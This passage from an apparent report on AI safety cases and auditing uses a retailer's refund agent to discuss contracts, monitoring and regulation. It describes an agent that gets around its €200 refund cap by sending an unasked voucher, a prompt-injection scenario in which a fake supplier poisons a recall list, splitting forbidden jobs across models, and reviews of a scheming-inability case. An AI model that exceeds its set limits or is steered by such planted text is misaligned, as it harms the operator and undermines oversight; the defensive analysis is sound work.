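Feakins, Habli and Morgan, three researchers at the University of York, made a more fundamental criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026). They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case before they build anything. They list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Frontier developers mostly write the argument once the model exists, and call the model safe because their tests found nothing wrong with it, which would not be enough to justify a new aircraft design.

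Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision the company has already made. They also found a flaw in the cyber template, which gives no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The evidence consists of plans for monitoring, revising the case and responding to emergencies. Good plans could show that the developer would react to a new kind of attack, but not that there is no risk of one.

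The criticism of timing seems right, though Goemans and colleagues did say they were addressing only the decision to release and offering a proof of concept. Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that follows two hazards through development, release and later use: a model that conceals its real aims, and one that helps make weapons of mass destruction. They don't show that it would catch a danger the other approach misses.

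The refund agent is in a better position than a frontier model here. The claim about cards is strong because the agent's builder chose early on to let ordinary code make the payments. Only test results support the claim about wrong decisions.

### Fixed requirements or goals

Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn successful safety-case arguments into fixed standards. They see the safety case as a product of goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator says what a company must achieve and the company works out how. A template of permitted designs and pass marks partly prescribes how, so the objection applies to it too.

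Energy, petrochemicals and transport once relied on detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules didn't encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system, as Buhl and colleagues recount. In several industries, including nuclear power, a regulator now has to approve a safety case before it grants a licence. A safety case can deal with a design that nobody foresaw, and it leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, who usually knows the system best. Fixed rules, by contrast, go out of date and give a company no reason to do more than they require.

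Rules are much easier to inspect, though. Two auditors will probably agree on whether a model can call the payment function directly, but they may disagree about whether a retailer has made fraud "acceptably unlikely". Safety cases can also be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator was strict. Companies can exploit either system by finding a gap in the rules or by writing a persuasive case for an inadequate design.

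Buhl and colleagues list conditions that favour safety cases: experts can't yet say which precautions work, rules are slow to change, developers know far more than regulators, the risk is high, and only a few well-funded companies have to comply. Most of these seem to fit frontier models. Refund agents are close to the opposite, with thousands of small builders, modest losses and a safe design an engineer can describe in a paragraph. Fixed requirements seem better for them, as long as a retailer with an unusual design can submit its own argument instead.

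The two approaches can work together. Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that ISO 26262, the car standard with the table of recommended redundancy, also requires a safety case. A retailer that follows the template could file a short standard argument and add its own evidence for the claims that depend on its customers and staff.

### Copied reasoning and confirmation bias

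A standard argument is easy to copy without thinking. A retailer could paste in "our test emails resemble real fraud" without looking at the fraud it receives. Language models make this easier because they can produce a tidy argument in seconds. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a coherent document no longer shows that anybody understands the system. They propose that the decision-maker write a statement of their own understanding and then answer questions about it. The retailer's manager, for example, might have to predict what the agent would do if the parcel database went down. The team has devised such tests but has not yet given them to anyone.

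Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs, is an older worry. Hobbs writes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of it. The software company BlackBerry QNX cites some evidence that a popular diagram format, Goal Structuring Notation, encourages the bias because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. A template could make this worse, because the analyst would start from a conclusion somebody else wrote.

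The usual reply is to make the search for objections, or defeaters, part of the case. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, consider vigorous and sceptical debate the best defence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest three rounds: the team that wrote the case looks for defeaters, then colleagues from outside the team try to break the argument, and finally outsiders do. The team revises the case after each round and records the doubts that remain. The challengers will also be biased, but in the opposite direction, which helps only if they have enough time and independence. That is doubtful when the developer pays them and has already announced a release date.

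Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week examining the case for three months. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that it never defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. It also relied on the premise that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm.

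The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm, but losses from the CrowdStrike outage exceeded that in Britain alone. DeepMind's premise therefore needs better support than an analogy with supervised employees. The reviewers could find this weakness because DeepMind had published its argument step by step.

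### How much confidence to place in the argument

Even a good argument leaves some doubt, and the doubt grows with each claim the argument depends on. If a safety case needs seven independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely, the chance that all seven are true is only about 70%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated that a developer would need 99.3% confidence in every part of a seven-part fragment of the cyber template to be 95% confident in its conclusion. They doubt that anyone could reach this for claims about the future, and a complete case would have many more parts.

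They also tried to estimate how likely the template's defeaters were to hold. They asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini about each one, showed the copies a summary of the answers, and repeated this for up to five rounds. Seven of the eight defeaters received estimates between 62% and 73%. The exception, at 19%, was that a scheming model would get past attempts to draw out its abilities through further training. Repeated runs gave similar numbers, but copies of a single small model can agree with one another and still be wrong. The method had been better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on a selection of questions, but those questions were about world events, not gaps in a safety argument.

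A developer can gain confidence in a claim by supporting it in separate ways, such as using both a code review and a formal proof for the card claim. As with a pair of guards, a second method adds less if it shares a weakness with the first, such as the assumption that nobody could change the card on an order.

An overall percentage can also look more exact than it is. BlackBerry QNX gives an example in which rough guesses such as "about 60%" combine into a confidence of 78.73662772635%. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) note that there are many methods for assessing confidence but little is known about their use in practice. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that working out the numbers improved the argument even where the numbers were hard to defend. Two of the DeepMind reviewers had a similar experience when they weighed the evidence formally. A template should therefore require the weakest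 claims and the reasons for doubting them, and make a single confidence figure optional.

### Whether templates help reviewers

Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, according to Buhl and colleagues, but there is little empirical evidence that they work. There seems to be no published experiment on whether a reusable template helps reviewers judge a safety case more accurately, though it plausibly could. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers who have to search the documents for the argument before they can assess it, and safety case writers who assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. A standard layout should at least make the argument easier to find.

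Related research is only modestly encouraging. Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues tested a format that breaks an argument into standard parts, much as a safety case does, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*. Participants used it to evaluate and explain two articles of about 2,000 words, and it helped with only one of them. Participants found the structures hard to produce, and their versions of the same article varied greatly. A ready-made template would spare people that difficulty, but might also hide differences in how they read the argument.

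Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that in experiments, master's students understood risk assessments better from tables than from icon-based diagrams. But a reviewer can understand an argument and still miss its flaws. A better experiment would give one group of reviewers the refund argument in template form and another group the same content in ordinary prose, leave the unfair comparison between agent and staff in both versions, and count how many in each group notice it.

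## Combining modules and updating them

The refund agent's safety argument relies on test results for the model that reads the emails and a code review for the program that pays. Once assessors have approved both parts, other retailers will want to install them without repeating the assessment. But assessors approve a module for particular conditions, and the next system may not meet those conditions.

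### Contracts between modules

Engineers can write such conditions into an *assume-guarantee contract*. The assumption describes what the module's surroundings must provide, and the guarantee describes how the module must behave as long as they provide it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a refund policy as an example. If a policy service provides valid authorisation data, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. In symbols, a module M satisfies its contract if

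behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ not-A

where G contains every behaviour that meets the guarantee, and not-A contains every behaviour in which the assumption fails. Once the assumption has failed, nothing the module does counts as a breach, even if it pays every fraudster who writes in.

Modules fit together when the guarantees of some cover the assumptions of others. The refund agent's contracts might look like this:

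| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender check | Only the customer can send from the customer's address | Every email that passes comes from an authenticated customer |
| Reading module | All text comes from an authenticated customer | The form matches what the text claims in at least 99% of cases |
| Payment code | The list of recalled products is correct | Refunds of up to €200 go to the original card, and only if the goods are back or on the recall list |

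Staff have always updated the recall list by hand. To save them time, the developers add a tool that passes suppliers' messages to the reading module, which picks out the product number and updates the list. A fraudster then poses as a shoe supplier and announces a recall of a €180 shoe. The reading module accurately records what the message claims, so the shoe goes on the list and the payment code issues refunds without waiting for returns. If the fraudster's friends have bought 50 pairs, they keep both the shoes and the refunds, and the retailer loses €9,000. If the 50 refunds are spread over a day, they probably won't trigger an alarm that goes off only when the hourly total doubles.

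No module malfunctioned. The reading module worked as it had in its tests, but it relied on senders being authenticated, and nobody had authenticated the supplier. The new tool had also removed the staff check that kept the recall list correct. The 3,000 malicious emails in the release test all looked like customers' emails, so a perfect score provided no evidence about suppliers' messages. The developers could have prevented the loss by labelling each text with its source, restricting the reading module to customers' emails, and leaving the recall list to staff.

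Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent checks contracts while an agent runs. It blocks actions that would permanently violate an assumption or a guarantee, and it records which of the two failed so that developers know what to repair. If a guarantee failed, they have to fix the agent, but if an assumption failed, they have to fix the agent's surroundings or get the module approved for the new surroundings.

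### Parts built for an unknown system

Carmakers have long bought parts whose makers didn't know which car they would end up in. The car standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The maker of a microcontroller develops the chip for an assumed safety requirement, risk level and surroundings. It might assume, for example, that a separate circuit cuts the power within ten milliseconds of an error signal. The carmaker then has to confirm each assumption for the actual car. If one is false, somebody has to change the car or the chip, or show that the difference does no harm.

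A library of AI modules could work in the same way, with two added difficulties. First, an assumption such as "incoming emails resemble the ones in our tests" is much harder to confirm than a time of ten milliseconds. Second, carmakers employ safety engineers to confirm assumptions, while a small shop may install a refund module in an afternoon without such help. A template should therefore admit only modules whose assumptions the buyer can confirm, and preferably those whose assumptions software can check during operation.

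### Safe models in unsafe combinations

Researchers have shown that people can misuse combinations of models that each seem safe when tested alone. The user splits a forbidden job into pieces, giving the difficult ones, which look harmless in isolation, to a capable, well-guarded model and the rest to a weaker model without safeguards. A retailer could create a similar risk by accident if its delivery agent gave the order number to anyone who supplied a name and postcode, and another agent accepted an order number as proof of purchase. Each agent could pass its own tests, since the danger arises only when someone uses the first agent's order number with the second.

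A model's safety in conversation is also a poor guide to its safety when using tools. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which sixteen agents scored 68.4% for content safety and 30.4% for behavioural safety.

They propose three layers, each with its own contract, in which each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules, such as not entering rooms during rest periods. The second checks whether the robot is certified for the building's current condition, and removes from the plan a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third controls speed and movement.

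If each of the three layers works 99% of the time, all three work together at least 97% of the time. Correlated failures weaken a pair of guards, but they don't lower this figure, because every layer has to work anyway. The 97% applies only while the robot stays within its certified conditions, because the later guarantees are void outside them. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no design with fewer than three layers can be adequate, which seems more convincing for a robot than for an email agent with nothing to steer. They list systems of several agents as an open problem.

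Even with good contracts, somebody has to examine each new combination. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) finds that reusing the arguments for individual modules reduces repeated verification, but compatibility checks still depend on the combination. A library of twelve modules contains 66 possible pairs. Its maintainers could publish the pairs they have tested and leave the buyer to test the others.

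### Templates that software can read

A retailer with forty modules can't compare their assumptions by reading PDFs. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a family of machine-readable file formats for security requirements, available in XML, JSON and YAML. A catalogue file lists controls. A profile selects and adjusts some of them, as a baseline or an overlay does. A component definition records which controls a product supports, and a system security plan records how one organisation has implemented them. Other files hold assessment plans, results and weaknesses that still need fixing. NIST already distributes SP 800-53 in OSCAL.

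If a template's author changes a requirement, software can use such files to list every system that relies on the old version. But an OSCAL file that records "refunds go only to the original card" doesn't stop a payment to another card. For that, the template needs a rule that a program can enforce. An invented entry might combine the two:

```yaml
module: refund-agent
template_version: 1.4
assume:
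  - text_source == authenticated_customer
guarantee:
  - refund.amount <= 200
  - refund.card == order.card
if_assumption_fails: block and notify owner
reopen_approval_on: [model, tool, permission, data_source, purpose, incident]
```

In ContrAgent, developers build rules, called contracts, from simple tests, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool, what amount it entered, or how many calls it has made. The system turns each contract into a small state machine that advances with every action. The same machine can block actions live or grade old logs. The contracts don't depend on the model, so retailers with different models could use the same library. Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent was competitive with language-model judges and other guards on four benchmarks and took far less time per call.

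Some rule languages can require approval before a refund but can't require a confirmation email after it. ContrAgent can express both rules, but it can't block a missing confirmation, because that rule fails only when the session ends without the email.

Other requirements are hard to put in this form for more fundamental reasons. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI and decides whether it may run. Every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a prohibition such as "never open the safe", such evidence can prove every violation but can't always prove compliance. One example program searches for an even number that isn't the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one, so it is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an old problem in number theory, is true. The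 program passed every test of up to a million steps.

A second kind of rule requires that a program's output not depend on a secret, and a third requires that every request eventually get an answer. For both kinds, no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. A time limit makes all three kinds of rule checkable, but in the worst case the checker has to run the program for nearly the whole limit.

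These are worst-case results, and in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, trouble was untypical. A gatekeeper can also stay safe by refusing whatever it can't certify, at the price of refusing some harmless programs. For a template author, the results are mainly a reason to word requirements carefully:

| Requirement | Difficulty for software | Better wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No refund goes to a card that isn't on the order | None, because code can check each payment before making it | The same |
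| Every customer gets an answer | The answer might still come tomorrow | Every customer gets an answer within 24 hours |
| Replies never depend on other customers' data | A single reply doesn't show what it would have been with different data | The agent's account can't read other customers' orders |
| Test emails resemble real fraud | Resemblance is a judgement | A named employee compares the tests with last quarter's frauds and signs the result |

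Software cannot check the last row even after it is reworded, because a program can confirm that somebody signed but not that the person looked.

### When to reopen an approval

The entry above lists six events that reopen the agent's approval. They don't all call for the same amount of work:

| Event | What may have changed | Minimum to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | How the agent reads emails and which attacks work on it | Ordinary requests, malicious emails and the guards' joint miss rate |
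| New tool | What the agent can do, alone or with its other tools | Design review and tests of the tool in combination |
| New permission | How much damage a failure can do | Design review and risk tier |
| New data source | Who can write text that reaches the model | Every contract with an assumption about the source, and new attack tests |
| New purpose | Which harms matter | The whole template |
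| Incident or near-miss | Confidence in whatever failed | The parts that failed, with new tests based on the event |

Contracts between modules can limit how much has to be checked again after an update. The payment code does not rely on the form's contents being true, so its approval still holds when the retailer replaces the reading model. Without that separation, the retailer would have to re-examine the whole system after each update, and would probably put off updates, including security fixes.

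### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get some changes authorised in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a maker to include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application for a device. According to FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the methods set out in the plan. Any other significant change still requires a new application.

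The refund agent's template could contain a similar plan. It might allow a newer version of the same model if none of 3,000 fresh malicious emails succeeds and the rate of wrong decisions rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points. It would not allow new tools or a higher refund cap. Twelve monthly updates give bad versions twelve chances to pass by luck, so each update should have to meet the stricter pass marks that a template applies to retries.

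A plan like this works best for changes that people can describe beforehand, such as retraining a scan reader on images from another hospital. A new general-purpose model may get better at reading complaints but also follow hidden instructions more readily, and no plan can list every possible difference. Evaluating such a change therefore has to rely more on test results than on the description.

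The device maker also decides when to change its own software, but a retailer that rents a model over the internet may not have that control. Lee and colleagues point out that outside suppliers can update a model without notice, so the owner of a system can't count on keeping the configuration that assessors approved. The retailer should use a fixed, dated model version if the supplier offers one, record the version with each refund, and negotiate a notice period long enough to repeat the tests. Suppliers eventually retire fixed versions, though, and they may also change the filters or instructions around a model without changing its name.

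The retailer can look for unannounced changes to the model by sending it the same 200 emails every night and comparing the completed forms. If an update alters the result for 1% of emails, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 forms will differ. For an update that affects one email in 1,000, the chance is only 18%. These figures hold only if the 200 emails are a random sample and an unchanged model fills in the form the same way each time, which the retailer would have to confirm. If the forms change without explanation, the agent can fall back to drafting replies until somebody has repeated the release tests.

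### Safety cases tied to live measurements

Comparing forms shows that the model has changed, but not whether the agent is still safe enough. In a *dynamic safety case*, live measurements support the claims, and a claim reopens when its measurement crosses a limit. Lee and colleagues outline three pieces of software for this: a builder to bring new test and monitoring results into the safety case, a validator to let a regulator or other assessor check it, and a registry to store the approved versions.

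How quickly such a system detects a problem depends on how many decisions the retailer checks. Suppose the safety case claims that the agent gets at most 1.5% of decisions wrong, and clerks recheck 200 decisions a week. At a 1.5% error rate, they would find three mistakes a week on average. If the retailer reopens the claim whenever clerks find eight or more mistakes in a week, an agent with that error rate would cause a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. But if the error rate doubles to 3%, clerks would find eight or more mistakes in only about a quarter of weeks, so the problem would go unnoticed for about four weeks on average. The agent decides about 8,500 emails a day, so it would make about 3,500 extra mistakes in that time.

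Rechecking 1,000 decisions a week, with a limit of 25 mistakes, gives about the same rate of false alarms and catches the doubled error rate within the first week 84% of the time. At three minutes per decision, staff would spend 50 hours a week on rechecking instead of 10. The retailer could use the larger sample for a month after every update and the smaller one otherwise.

Live measurements are much weaker for harms that nobody reports. A successful fraud looks like an ordinary refund in the logs, so a claim about fraud could stay marked green for months while losses grow. The weekly planted attacks from the test plan would test that claim better.

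### What NIST's proof shows

Guards can also become less effective even when nobody changes the system, because attackers learn. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, and that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules.

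*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) considers a policy that blocks some prompts and a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The main theorem assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. Under these assumptions, for any checker there is a true statement that it can't verify, whatever proof anyone offers.

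The statement in question is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks. The argument adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because adding harmless words to one produces another. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.
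2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some prompt, however large n is. Then somebody could write a program that tries every prompt and every proof until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
3. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount for everything else. For a large enough n, it is shorter than n bits.
4. It would therefore output a prompt that no program of that length can output, which is a contradiction.

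Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The unverifiable statement concerns the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompt that the statement mentions. A policy that blocks every prompt meets all the theorem's assumptions, yet no prompt can evade it.

Another theorem extends the result to real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The argument has a further gap here, because the contradiction arises only if the checker, which the search program contains, is smaller than the longest prompts. A million tokens of text take up about four megabytes, while a guard model with four billion parameters takes up several gigabytes. Because the number of prompts is finite, a complete table of correct verdicts also exists in principle, although nobody could compile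 it.

Vassilev's practical advice is still sound because experience supports it. Attackers keep finding ways past filters that did well in tests. NIST's announcement recommends that specialists constantly look for new attacks, that developers update the guards against each one, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have, and the proof contains no method for constructing one.

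If a guard has to interpret language, as an email filter does, its template entry needs a review date, a person responsible for updates and a way to send new rules to every adopter. The rule that refunds go only to the original card requires no such interpretation, so it can stay fixed until the payment system changes.

### Returning the lessons of an incident

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies write that it may also apply to those that deploy them. They define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions, such as unauthorised financial transactions, that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A *near-miss*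 is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

Suppose the retailer lets its agent send goodwill vouchers. A customer is owed €380, and the refund cap is €200. The agent refunds €200 and, without instruction, gets around the cap by sending a voucher for the remaining €180. If the payment system had rejected the voucher, this would have been a near-miss. If a customer had hidden an instruction to send the voucher in an email, the agencies would not treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident, because they count prompt injection as an instruction. A template should reopen the approval in all three cases, since each reveals the same weakness.

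The practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, the agencies want operators to restrict permissions, build a way to stop the agent quickly, define severity levels, and rehearse. They tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. After an incident, the operator keeps the evidence, stops the activity, and has to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. For the retailer, this means telling the agent not to combine refunds with vouchers and also having the payment code apply one cap to the total value a customer receives for an order.

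That repairs the system at only one shop. The last three practices, on coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, could spread the lesson beyond that shop, although the agencies don't describe how to add it to a template. The template's author could require adopters to report incidents and near-misses in a common format that includes the template version, the contract that failed and the repair. For the voucher case, the author would then widen the cap in the template to cover anything of value, add the case to the private test set, and give adopters a deadline for both.

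It isn't settled who should do which part of this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users among the work still to do. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61. Until then, a template should name the person at the retailer who reports an incident, the contact at the model's supplier, and whoever has the authority to switch the agent back on.

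## Auditing a system against its template

The retailer declares the refund agent's purpose, runs most of the tests and reports the agent's incidents. An insurer or regulator that doesn't want to rely only on the retailer's account needs an independent audit.

### The audit in order

The auditor starts by writing down what the audit covers, because "the refund agent" could mean the language model, the whole system behind the Dutch mailbox, or every copy the retailer runs, including one that developers use to test new instructions. The auditor also records the model version, instructions, filter thresholds, tools, permissions, template version and months under review.

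A careless choice of scope can make a correct audit misleading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing developers of the most capable models, calls this an abstraction error. An auditor may examine a company's safest system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. Or someone may relax a filter or turn on a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply to the system even though the model is the same.

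Next, the auditor needs access. For the refund agent, this means the logs, the payment code, a test account, the payment provider's own statements, and time with the clerks who handle held emails. Both sides should agree in advance on what the auditor may publish. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

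Then the auditor checks the records. Software can test every refund in the period against the fixed rules, for example that none exceeded €200 or went to a card that wasn't on the order. The auditor uses a sample for questions that need a person, such as whether the email described a damaged shoe. The sample shouldn't come only from the agent's log, because some refunds may be missing from it. The auditor can pick 300 refunds at random from the payment provider's statements and look for each one in the log. If 1% of refunds are missing from the log, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

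The auditor can repeat some of the retailer's tests to check whether it ran them as described. Suppose the retailer reports no successes in 3,000 malicious emails, and the auditor sends 300 of them again. If 1% of those emails work, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If one in 500 works, which is twice the template's limit, the chance is only 45%. A small repeat can expose a careless or invented report, but it could easily miss one that slightly understates the success rate. The auditor should also write some new emails, since the developers may have tuned the agent to the old ones.

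The auditor then inspects the running system by reading the live settings, trying to edit an address from the agent's account, and pressing the stop button to time how long payments take to halt. With the managers' consent, the auditor can also buy a few pairs of shoes under ordinary names and send refund requests, some with hidden instructions, without telling the developers when. Because the orders are real, they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

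The report lists each departure from the template with the evidence for it and its likely consequences. The retailer may correct factual errors but shouldn't negotiate the conclusions. Someone at the retailer gets a deadline to fix each departure, and the auditor then repeats the failed test instead of accepting a screenshot of the new setting. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse when one of them stops being true. They suggest periodically reviewing things that change slowly, such as management, reviewing again after events such as a release or an incident, and automatically monitoring settings that can change daily. The retailer could have software compare the live settings with the audited ones every night.

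### Documents and behaviour

Many audits only review documents because this is cheaper than testing the system and needs less access. The table shows what each kind of audit could find in the refund agent.

| Problem | Audit of documents | Audit of behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No manager accepted the remaining risks in writing | Finds it | Misses it |
| The release test used an older model | Finds it if the test report gives the version | Finds it only if the new model performs differently |
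| The agent's account can edit addresses, although the permission list rules this out | Misses it | Finds it when the auditor tries |
| The email filter is off for the Belgian mailbox | Misses it if the configuration file is wrong | Finds it with a few test emails to that mailbox |
| Clerks release every held email | Finds it if the retailer records their decisions | Finds it with planted attacks |
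| An attack works that nobody has thought of | Misses it | Probably misses it |

A real deployment also lacked a filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. A few test prompts through the contractors' interface probably would have revealed this, but even an accurate description of the classifiers would not have.

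Behavioural tests are also limited, because they can't show why the agent did well. An agent that blocks every planted email this week may have no owner, no plan for model updates and no record of who approved it. A template should require both kinds of audit, and the certificate should state which parts of the template the auditor tested and which they only read about.

### The EU's routes to conformity

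The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, in which the provider shows before sale that its system meets the legal requirements. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does this through *internal control*, which requires no outside review. The provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

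Biometric systems can require assessment by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The provider may choose internal control instead only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue as a substitute. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual assessment, which often involves a notified body.

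The refund agent needs neither route. Even if it also decided who may pay in instalments, which is a high-risk use, the retailer could still do the assessment itself. The Act would then require a good deal of paperwork but no audit before release.

A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Providers that follow one get a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities must assume the system meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. According to a draft request from the Commission to the standards bodies, the presumption applies to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but only as far as the standard covers them. These articles include requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. If a standard on logging leaves out tool calls, following it doesn't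 show that the system logs them adequately.

A published standard creates the presumption only after the European Commission has checked that it reflects the law and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The standards are long overdue. In October 2025 the responsible bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted exceptional measures to finish them by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), these included having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes the drafts as still at varying stages a month later. It is now the last quarter of 2026, and the Commission's FAQ still lists the first standards as expected this year, after which the Commission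 will review them. Providers will therefore probably have to wait until 2027 for a presumption of conformity they can rely on. They have some time, because the rules for listed high-risk uses don't start until December 2027.

A notified body doesn't guarantee a thorough examination either. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, approved its quality system after visits it had announced in advance. Patients took PIP's certificate as approval of the implants, although it was mostly about documents. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU made unannounced visits compulsory in new rules for medical devices that year.

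### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this kind of misunderstanding with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far they can trust an audit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment |
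| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computer use; full safety documents; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside all models; training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
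| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements, so a typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no sign of a certain ability. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying an arms-control treaty and think an agreement between the United States and China might need it.

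The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, as not yet feasible in January 2026, but says they might become possible in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment began soon. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in demand for audits. That is a reason for some caution about the claim that companies need more expensive audits, though the argument doesn't depend on the contributors' neutrality.

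These prices are too high for the refund agent. Even the cheapest level could cost about as much as the €332,000 a year that the agent is expected to lose under the invented figures used earlier. A template author can still use the last column of the table to state on each certificate what the audit could not have found.

### New York's hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, puts the penalties at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the audit as a study of disparate impact, which compares how often a tool favours people of different races and sexes. A tool could therefore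 pass while rejecting good candidates, as long as it did so equally often in every group.

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because they might not use such a tool, or might have decided for themselves that their tool falls outside the definition. The paper's title refers to the fact that an outsider can't tell these cases from a violation.

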